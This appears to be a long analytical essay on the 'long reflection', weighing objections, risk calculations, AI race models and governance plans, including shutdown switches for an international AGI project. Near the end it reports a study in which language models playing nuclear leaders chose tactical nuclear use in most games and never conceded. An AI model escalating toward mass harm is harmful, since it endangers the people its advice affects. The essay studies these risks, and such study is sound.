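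People would also disagree about what belongs on the list. From a pro-life point of view, the greatest present wrong is more than 70 million abortions a year. Many socialists would name extreme inequality, and many religious believers would name the spread of atheism. If each group could make its own prohibitions permanent, little would remain open. MacAskill also warns that a minimal set of norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. A short list of things that nobody may do to anyone else seems less dangerous than a description of the ideal society because it excludes few good futures, but it could still omit a serious wrong, as people wrote laws for thousands of years without thinking that they should prohibit slavery.

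Delay would also prolong existing harms. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that factory farms kill over 70 billion land animals a year. At that rate, over 21 trillion would die during a 300-year reflection. Past reforms often happened because the people who suffered organised and protested. Farm animals can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain, so more centuries of debate might not bring their interests to anyone's attention.

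This is a serious objection to any reflection that postpones moral reform until the inquiry is complete. It has much less force against Ord's version, which delays only radical and irreversible steps. For example, a government could close factory farms now and allow them again if the arguments against them turned out to be wrong, but it could not reverse the deaths of animals killed while it deliberated.

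## Can safety come first without settling anything?

Ord's long reflection would postpone irreversible steps, but making the world safe enough for that reflection may require some of them. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker 2020) raised this circularity objection, and *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) developed it.

### The choices that safety requires

A world in which nobody could start a nuclear war, release an engineered pathogen or build an unsafe superintelligence would be very different from ours. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* quotes Stocker, who expects such a world to need a global government or a single dominant power, with authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own interests. But the reflection is meant to answer questions such as how to divide power and how much freedom to give up for safety.

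Surveillance raises the same problem. Stopping a small group from making a pathogen in secret requires watching what small groups do, and a state that can watch everyone may never give up that ability. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that existential security will take major changes to norms and institutions, to give humanity the prudence and patience it needs. If new institutions weren't enough, safety might even require changing human nature by engineering more patient people, but Ord gives genetic improvement as an example of a step that should wait for the reflection.

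Ord warns that a world government, as a single point of control, could increase existential risk, either through global totalitarianism or by making bad values permanent. He guesses that humanity would do better with the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", just enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a permanent world government among the things that could become locked in after AGI arrives. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further, arguing that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall.

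A minimal treaty settles much less than a world government does, and countries could later change it. But a safeguard that people can easily undo gives less protection. Suppose a treaty comes up for renewal every 30 years, and countries have a 95% chance of renewing it each time. The treaty then has a 60% chance of lasting 300 years without a lapse, and practically no chance of lasting 10,000. Each renewal would have to be about 99% certain for the treaty to have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years. A lapse need not be fatal, because the next generation could restore the treaty. Still, a treaty that countries are 99% certain to renew each time is close to permanent in practice.

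Stocker and Hanson are therefore right that humanity can't make itself safe without settling anything, but it may not have to settle very much. A permanent ban on making smallpox, for instance, would rule out few good futures. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues for ending the acute period of risk, and the time pressure that comes with it, before making any lasting decisions, though it admits that some of the details may be tricky. Time pressure is a good reason to choose safeguards first, because people in a hurry would probably make worse mistakes in choosing humanity's final values than they will make in choosing safeguards.

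### How much change would have to stop?

Hanson's main argument is about ordinary social change. Many people make small, correlated choices, and within a few decades these can add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be extremely hard to reverse. Nobody voted to rebuild the world's cities around the car, for example, but few cities could now do without it. Hanson thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes and pandemics.

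That much control would also change the people living under it. Hanson expects them to get used to a static world of discussion, and he expects many to come to see it as ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if 20 blocs of countries all had to agree, and each was independently 90% likely to be willing, the chance of all 20 being willing at once would be only 12%.

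In July 2026 Ord called Hanson's criticism an attack on a straw man, because he would postpone only radical steps. But Hanson could reasonably have got a different impression from MacAskill, who in 2018 described a civilisation that would spend tens of thousands of years "just to engage in this research project".

*How to Make the Future Better* gives an example of the narrower kind of restraint. It suggests that countries delay large-scale space settlement, through a treaty or through precedents set by the leading powers, especially the United States. They might ban the ownership of certain space resources, or require many countries to approve any claim in advance. Ordinary life on Earth would continue. Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so he and Ord mainly disagree about how many areas and for how long.

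The narrower version avoids most of the control that Hanson objects to, but it also allows the gradual changes he describes. After three centuries, people would have made many practically irreversible changes, and nobody would have chosen the combined result. Ord seems comfortable with this because he thinks past moral progress came from an equally messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He is wary of organising the process more formally, in case that makes getting stuck more likely.

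Several readers defended the idea against Hanson in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. One pointed out that most of human history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, so people may be well suited to a static world. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because earlier societies had few ways to change faster, whereas a reflecting society would have to leave powerful inventions unused. The same reader thought that even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI.

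Hanson answered that he would prefer his "age of em", an imagined economy of computer copies of human minds ("ems"), to a reflection that never ended, even if the economy had no constraints on it. He also doubted that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve that economy. Better estimates of risk would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides want different futures.

### Dai and Ord on what comes first

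Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published on 24 July 2026, argues that humans are too flawed, and not just too short of time, to build superintelligence or oversee it. In Dai's view, they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and tend not to realise it. They compete for status in ways that often penalise careful thought, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. They also understand too little about how philosophy works to know how to fix these faults. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to correct even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence.

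One of Dai's examples of overconfidence is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes before it collapsed. A reader objected that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than a philosophical mistake. The reader may well be right, but Dai's general claim doesn't depend on this example.

Ord replied that he strongly agreed and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He added that people would also need more scientific knowledge, to understand what is possible and what they would lose by taking each irreversible step. He was less sure what it would mean to say that humans are bad at philosophy.

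Dai and Ord disagree about whether security or reflection should come first. *The Long (Self-)Correction* and the discussion beneath it show that Dai expects existential security only once the correction is largely finished, because Dai fears that traps and overconfidence could ruin the process even if humanity had removed every other danger. Ord would still deal with the most urgent dangers first, but he accepts that his plan is a simplification if it means eliminating every trap before any reflection begins.

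Ord's definition of existential catastrophe supports Dai, because a reflection that went permanently wrong would count as one. Suppose humanity eliminated all outside dangers, but the yearly chance of a permanent mistake in its thinking began at 0.2% and fell steadily, halving every century, as people corrected their flaws. The cumulative risk would be about 25%, with 13 percentage points of it in the first century. That world would not be secure when the reflection began. But Ord can still be right about what to do first, because a nuclear war would interrupt both philosophy and the correction of human flaws.

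Dai's order has its own difficulty. One reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected the answer was never. Another thought the main bottleneck was large-scale coordination, which humanity would need both to contain the dangers and to carry out any correction. That seems right, so people would have to fix at least one of their flaws before either plan could start.

A third reader suggested the easier target of preventing only the few mistakes that nobody could undo, such as an AI takeover. Societies learn by trial and error, so they may correct themselves without much help as long as their mistakes stay small and slow enough to survive. This approach is close to Ord's view, and it requires much less agreement about what is wrong with people.

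### Before or after superintelligence, again

Dai also asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence. Ord said he had pictured the reflection coming first, and thought MacAskill had too. He reasoned that humanity doesn't have to accept the risk of building superintelligence at all. He said an ideally managed world would develop many narrower and safer tools to help it think, like Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. It would delay each dangerous technology until it had found a safer version or was sure the risk was low or unavoidable.

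Ord's recollection of MacAskill's view is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's 2018 interviews, which mostly placed the reflection afterwards. MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, also fits more naturally with a world that already has superintelligence. Dai reads it that way, and Forethought's essay on viatopia begins with the lack of any positive vision for what comes after superintelligence. But the essay also recommends aiming for viatopia during the transition. MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that people want whatever their other goals are. A viatopia would have the equivalent for a whole society, including scientific knowledge and the ability to gain from trade.

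The circularity objection takes a different form depending on whether the reflection happens before or after superintelligence. Before superintelligence, somebody has to stop everyone from building it for centuries, without its help. A reader of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* expected AGI within a century or two, and worried that a reflection lasting several centuries would finish too late for its conclusions to matter. After superintelligence, enforcement would be much easier, but humanity would already have taken the largest irreversible step, because somebody would have decided what the superintelligence aims at and whom it obeys. Even a viatopia is supposed to be hard to overturn, so the people who set it up would have to settle at least that arrangement in advance.

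A shorter pause to work on particular questions might be a compromise. *Wei Dai's Shortform* names three problems that may take decades to solve without more advanced AI. Treating AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness. Defending people against AI persuasion may depend on understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good. The third problem, preventing AI from concentrating power, may have no good solution. Even a pause of several decades would expose humanity to other dangers for far less time than Ord's centuries of reflection would.

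People would also have to find any pause attractive enough to accept. A reader of Dai's essay thought supporters should say what level of technology the world would be content to stop at. Perhaps the AI of 2031, used well for long enough, could cure cancer and bring everyone up to an American middle-class standard of living. People who expected that might see less reason to break an agreement to pause.

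### What reflection would do to the yearly risk

A long reflection could make the world safer, mainly by postponing dangerous technologies, giving people time to build defences, and reducing the pressure on rivals to cut corners in a race. Ord guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of this century's risk, which suggests that less rivalry would help noticeably. But as the growth models showed, stopping all technological progress would leave existing dangers in place.

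Postponement could also make the world more dangerous. A longer wait means longer exposure to whatever dangers remain. An authority strong enough to enforce the delay could fall into the hands of people who would use it to rule permanently. And a society that avoided powerful technology might lose some of the skill it needed to defend itself.

The table combines these effects, using Ord's estimates for existing dangers and invented rates for the trends in pandemic risk and the chance of permanent capture. It treats superintelligence as a one-time risk of one in ten that leaves the other risks unchanged.

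| What the world does | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 300 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Builds superintelligence this century | 71% | 42% |
| Postpones superintelligence | 79% | 46% |
| Also postpones other radical steps | 89% | 69% |
| Also halves the pandemic risk every 50 years | 97% | 95% |
| Does all of this under an authority with a 0.05% yearly chance of permanent capture | 83% | 57% |
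| Has the same authority, but loses competence, so pandemic risk doubles every 200 years | 71% | 3% |

Over three centuries, capture and lost competence could cancel all the gains from restraint. Over a thousand years, they would make the reflecting world much more dangerous than one that had gone ahead. The risk of building superintelligence would also remain at the end, unless people had used the time to remove it.

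If they had removed it and the other good effects depended on the authority, the authority would be worth having over 300 years as long as its chance of permanent capture stayed below about 0.1% a year. If the full risk of superintelligence remained, the limit would be about 0.07%. Hardly any government has gone a thousand years without a coup, a conquest or a revolution. Most usurpers were later overthrown, so history alone doesn't show that such an authority would be too dangerous. But the technology that would let the authority enforce a ban for centuries could also help whoever captured it stay in power.

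### Would an insulated world think less well?

The last row of the table assumes that a society at rest becomes less competent. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that it would also become worse at moral thinking. Larks deliberately looked for ways the plan could go wrong and assumed fairly strict limits on growth, while acknowledging that MacAskill doesn't clearly call for them.

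On this account, practical pressures have limited how wrong people's beliefs can be. A tribe with foolish enough beliefs can no longer hunt, a badly informed army loses, and a firm that misunderstands its customers goes out of business. A reflecting world would have little war, no space settlement and perhaps little growth, so false beliefs would do their holders less harm. People would still adopt some ideas because the arguments for them were good. But other ideas spread because they are fun, because they make believers look virtuous, or because people shun those who disagree, and Larks fears that these would become dominant.

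The obvious objection is that winning a war or selling a product doesn't show that anyone's moral views are correct, since slave-owning empires won many wars. Larks has two answers. The first is that some moral questions depend partly on facts. For example, people learn what freedom is worth by seeing what happens to those who have it. The second and more important answer is that practical work trains people to follow a chain of reasoning and listen to new arguments, which they can then do in ethics. Engineering also raises the status of clear thinking, even among people who aren't engineers.

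Larks adds that without growth, one person can get richer only if someone else gets poorer. People would then put more effort into political struggles over resources, where moral arguments are useful. People who use moral arguments this way have already decided that their own side deserves more, and look for a theory to support it.

As evidence, Larks compares universities with businesses. Investors lose money when a firm puts political conformity ahead of productivity, but academics depend on the opinion of their peers and lose little by being biased. Larks gives no figures for this, and universities have also done much of the science that businesses rely on. They seem to do best in subjects where an experiment or a proof can show that a respected professor is wrong. That supports part of the argument, and ethics has few such tests.

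In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested a test: let people move freely and see which societies they choose. Larks finds two weaknesses in it. A society whose members have no children might be pleasant and attract many migrants, but it could not survive without the less popular society that raised them. MacAskill also wants to prevent any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others. That might mean closing the most attractive countries to migrants, and the test would stop working where it was most informative.

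### The case of isolated Japan

From the 1630s to the 1850s, Japan's rulers barred almost all travel abroad and allowed only limited foreign trade. Larks mentions in one sentence that, as far as Larks knows, this isolation brought the country no great advance.

Japan's record is better than that. In 1683 the mathematician Seki Takakazu developed a theory of determinants, a basic tool of algebra, at about the same time as Leibniz in Europe. Merchants in Osaka ran a rice futures market, which the government recognised in 1730. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia, about forty years before Western surgeons began using ether. Japanese mathematicians often ended their books with unsolved problems to challenge readers, which let them test one another without war or foreign rivals.

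Other parts of the record support Larks. Japanese science and industry were far behind Europe's by the 1850s. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to a dissection and saw that its drawings matched the body. He needed both a practical test and a foreign book to find the error in the traditional teaching. Moral change was slow too. Japan had more than two centuries of peace in which to reconsider its hereditary ranks, but the government abolished the legal status of outcasts only in 1871, after the country had opened.

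Japan is a poor test of the long reflection, however. Its rulers banned Christianity, censored books and punished dissent, so people were insulated from the world but not free to question their own society. The country also still had a lively commercial economy, one of the pressures that Larks thinks a reflecting world would lose. At most, Japan shows that a peaceful, isolated society can keep making intellectual progress in some fields while falling behind in others. A reflecting world would have the further disadvantage of having no foreign countries to learn from.

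Larks concludes that humanity should reflect while it grows and settles space. Ord's version of the reflection allows for growth, since medicine, engineering and trade would continue, and so would most of the practical tests. But it is incompatible with early space settlement, because settlers could make their values permanent before anyone had finished reflecting.

Dai lists the pursuit of status among humanity's flaws, while Larks fears what would happen without competition. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears when we distinguish competitions by what people have to do to win. An engineer gains status by building a bridge that stands up, but a moralist can gain it just by pleasing an audience. A world reflecting on its values would want more competition that rewards being right and less that rewards pleasing an audience, but nobody has yet worked out how to arrange that for ethics.

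### Ways the reflection itself could fail

Even well-organised reflection might change people in ways they wouldn't have wanted. In the comments on Larks's essay, Gloor points out that many altruists draw their dedication from a kind of desperation about the state of the world. In a world that had solved its urgent problems, ethics might feel more like finally writing the novel one had always meant to write. Gloor regards this change as neither good nor bad in itself. It would still affect the conclusions people reached, since those who had never seen a famine might care less about preventing suffering than those who had.

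Gloor also lists several ways reflection could go badly wrong. People faced with endless possibilities might break down, or settle on a set of values just to stop reflecting. Someone might use virtual reality to study different kinds of pleasure, then spend centuries there and forget the original question. Some arguments might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that anyone who tasted it would give up all their other values to get more, and would experience this as a moral discovery. AI assistants trained to be neutral might still influence people through their choice of words. Gloor thinks people could avoid all of these problems in theory, but some would be hard to avoid in practice.

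A reader of Dai's essay had the simpler worry that people can't know what they would value in circumstances they have never experienced. A teenager may be sure she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years and hate the job within a month. A civilisation that filled the universe with bliss could make the same mistake and be unable to undo it. The reader advised taking small steps and reassessing after each one, beginning with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The reader also considered holding future generations close to the values of 2026, but admitted that an earlier civilisation with the same idea would have preserved the duty of wives to obey their husbands.

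The same reader thought that moral progress came mostly from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, which suggests that several separate reflections might be safer than one. Suppose a single worldwide reflection has a 20% chance of going permanently wrong. If five communities reflected separately, each with the same independent chance, the chance that all five would fail is only about 0.03%. But the communities that succeeded would still have to persuade the others, who would be just as sure of their own conclusions. If all five took advice from the same AI model, their mistakes would no longer be independent. Five communities free to develop in their own ways would also be harder to police than one, which could make it easier for somebody to build a forbidden weapon.

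## Game theory and experiments: many powerful actors with unsettled values

Communities that reflect separately may catch one another's mistakes, but each is another place where a catastrophe could start. Suppose ten governments or companies each independently have a 0.1% chance a year of causing an existential catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 1% a year and 63% over a century, compared with 9.5% over a century for one alone. Extra actors add to cumulative risk exactly as extra years do, so ten actors over a century are as dangerous as one actor over a thousand years. For a 95% chance of completing a three-century reflection, each of the ten would have to keep its yearly risk below about 1 in 58,000.

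None of this depends on what the actors value. Ten governments that agreed completely about ethics would still have ten sets of laboratories and ten chains of command. Whether it is dangerous for them to leave their values unsettled is a separate and harder question.

### When the actors are not independent

Under deterrence, adding a nuclear power can lower or raise the total risk. A government that expects retaliation has a reason not to attack, so a second nuclear power can make the first one less dangerous. But deterrence has to work between every pair of rivals, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of powers, from one pair with two powers to 45 with ten. If each pair had a 0.1% yearly chance of a ruinous war, ten powers would face a risk of 4.4% a year. That estimate is too pessimistic for the real world, where most pairs of nuclear states have no dispute serious enough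 to start a war.

Shared defences lower everyone's risk. If ten countries jointly ran a system that stopped 90% of the disasters any of them might cause, the risk over a century would fall from 63% back to 9.5%. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that AI safety investments become more valuable as more developers share them, and that well-designed rules could therefore make cooperation each developer's best choice whatever the others do. This result is theoretical and would apply most clearly to discoveries that are easy to share, such as a test for a dangerous flaw.

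The actors may also copy one another's mistakes. A commenter on *AI and the Probability of Conflict* described an AI race in which everybody dies because all the competitors share a misplaced optimism about running more powerful systems. But copying can also be safer than judging independently. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a fatal technology to be safe. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead and kills everyone. If they all copy a single judgement, the chance is 10%. Independent judgement helps when the survivors of a failure can carry on, as the five reflecting communities could, but it increases the danger when a single failure would kill everyone.

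*The Polarity Problem* offers a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With twenty AGIs, there would be an 88% chance that at least one shared them, but most almost certainly would not. Twenty would be safer than a single dominant AGI only if those that did share them could protect people from the rest.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The number of dangerous actors could rise from ten to millions if a technology made mass destruction easy. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

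His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Much of what he describes would therefore fall short of an existential catastrophe.

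Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, or removed glass and metal from the economy, and eventually a few people would have begun destroying cities. Another kind of black ball might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. A third might give many people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster, as a much more severe form of global warming would. A fourth might carry a hidden danger, like a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the planet.

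Improving people's values would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. If a single success could end civilisation, the police would have to stop all 8,000. To have a 95% chance of doing so, they would have to keep each person's chance of success to about 1 in 156,000.

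He therefore looks to extremely effective preventive policing. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks strong global governance is the reliable remedy for dangers from states. Neither remedy can replace the other, because uniting the world's governments would not reduce the number of individuals able to build an easy weapon, and better surveillance at home would not stop one government from attacking another. Some dangers would require both, because a single country that refused to police its own people could put everyone else at risk.

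Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely but extreme cases. Hanson is right to ask for evidence of a trend, but the lack of a trend is only weak evidence of safety, because past damage is a poor guide to what a technology that nobody has invented yet could do.

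The authority that Bostrom describes would need to suppress only what a very large majority of people strongly oppose, so in principle it could leave nearly every moral question open. But its cameras could be used just as effectively for other purposes.

### One authority instead of many

Like Ord, Bostrom recognises the danger of a world government, which would be a "single point of failure". If such a government cut the ten actors' combined risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% a year, it would make the world safer only if its own chance of being permanently captured stayed below about 0.9% a year.

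In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four ways of governing AI by the dangers each involves. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless humanity changes course.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt to dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
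| American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and people less worried about losing control of AI would fill in the first column differently. But even the halt they favour does not get a low rating for lock-in.

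A single authority might also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI quickly went on to build superintelligence. The project might then be able to disarm every other military and block every rival, which would make it a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its own government could take it over first.

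Forethought argues that if this could happen, it would be better for several democratic governments to run the project, under an agreement that expires. Its argument for leaving out other countries rests partly on a rough count of the people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only by about ten more. This count measures moral diversity poorly, because the excluded billions may hold values that hardly anyone in the coalition shares.

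Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively turns the idea into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone.

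In addition to votes, the plan would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. Here having more actors makes the arrangement safer, because each can only stop the project when acting alone. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator, the chance of six or more doing so at once would be about 1 in 16,000. Authoritarian movements tend to spread between countries, so the true chance would be higher, but it should still be well below 10%.

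The agreement would end five years after the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, if not sooner, so that people could design permanent institutions with more time and better advice. It is uncertain whether the strongest member would then give up its position. Forethought acknowledges that the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and that it would be less likely than a project led by the United Nations to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a war.

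Countries left outside might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. To discourage this, Forethought proposes offering cooperative outsiders a share of the profits, access to the technology and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

### Models of AI races

Economists have studied why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes.

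When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 10. Even for the winner, the expected value of AGI is 8 − 20, or −12. But a firm that quits still faces an expected loss of 20, because the other four carry on. A firm that stays has a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 18.4. Every firm therefore stays in, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

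When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Some other policies have clearer benefits in the model. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals also slow down, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect.

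An older model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2013, includes how badly the winner would treat the loser. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student draft, combines it with Jones's work on growth and risk. In the combined model, two teams choose how aggressively to use AI, which makes everyone richer but may kill them. "Enmity" is the share of the winner's consumption that the loser would go without. The leading team uses just enough AI to convince the other that overtaking isn't worth the danger.

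In Currie's main example, each unit of AI use adds 10% to growth and 1% to existential risk, and the leader starts 1.8 units ahead. Currie's formulas then give the following chances of survival.

| Enmity | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 4% |

For 30% enmity, Currie reports a survival chance of 0.25%, compared with 0.67% under the best policy, but the formulas give 25% and 67%. These levels mean little, because at these settings even a planner with no rivals would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The direction of the effects is more informative. At 30% enmity, doubling the leader's head start would eliminate the extra danger from racing, as would a credible promise to treat the loser nearly as well as the winner. Forethought's offers to outsiders are an attempt at such a promise.

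Currie takes a rough value for enmity from the Second World War. By 1980 Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's, which suggests that the winners did not treat the losers very harshly. One generous peace is weak evidence, and a winner with superintelligence would need allies less than the United States did after 1945.

RAND, an American research organisation, modelled states that weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI or a great-power war. It found that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a similar argument from Aschenbrenner in 2024, that any arms control agreement close to superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a country could break out of it too easily.

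The essay rejects the comparison in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. But if a race is dangerous enough, each side may prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and would race only because it feared that the other side would. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing against a restrained rival is worth 8, racing against a racing rival is worth 3, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than 60% likely to hold back. Here, inspections could be enough to prevent a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the sides would also need penalties.

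All of these conclusions follow from assumed payoffs, and nobody can check them against a completed race to AGI. The most dependable result seems to be that more competitors make a race more dangerous, as long as the prize for coming first is large and everyone shares the harm.

### More nuclear states: Waltz against Sagan

The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest historical test of whether many powerful actors are more dangerous than a few. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might be better, provided the weapons spread slowly. He reasoned that retaliation would be so destructive that leaders would avoid provoking it even if they were unwise or did not share one another's values. Even a small arsenal could deter an attack if some of it was likely to survive.

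Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the weapons are controlled by large organisations, which are less rational than Waltz assumed. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger, armed forces may leave their weapons exposed, and complicated safety procedures can fail in ways nobody foresaw. The two men published their debate as a book in 1995.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. Sagan thought the war showed that the weapons had made Pakistan's army bolder, while Waltz thought the small scale of the fighting showed that deterrence had worked. Both could be right, since nuclear weapons may make small wars more likely and large ones less likely.

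The wider record cannot settle the matter either. The nine nuclear states have held their weapons for about 500 years combined, and there has been no nuclear war since 1945. If each state had an independent 0.1% chance a year of starting one, the chance of seeing no nuclear war would still be 61%. At 0.3% a year, it would be 22%. The record is therefore compatible with each new nuclear state adding noticeably to the danger or not adding to it at all.

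The Cold War suggests that the number of nuclear states may matter less than whether a state gains by striking first. Bostrom notes that strategists widely credit the stability of the later Cold War to the fact that, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Submarines were especially important because an attacker could not hope to find them all. If someone had invented an easy way to track them, the same two states could have become far more dangerous to each other. This supports Waltz's logic, but it also supports Sagan's worry about new nuclear states, which may take years to build weapons that can survive an attack.

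Waltz's argument applies poorly to superintelligence. If its first owner could disarm everyone else, as Forethought thinks possible, no rival would be able to retaliate.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers can run many invented crises with language models, whereas they can't rerun a real one, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, with governments. The results matter because officials are beginning to use such models for analysis. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the advice those humans receive.

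Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent was not told.

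Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Threats usually failed, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

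Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. In a game between two copies of Claude, both had high credibility, so each could believe the other's threats, but this did not bring stability. They reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh.

The 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats and signals, which in Payne's scale can include raising alert levels, and not to the use of weapons. The experiment was small. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the other features of those scenarios. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest.

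A much larger experiment had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and the description of the threat, then gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

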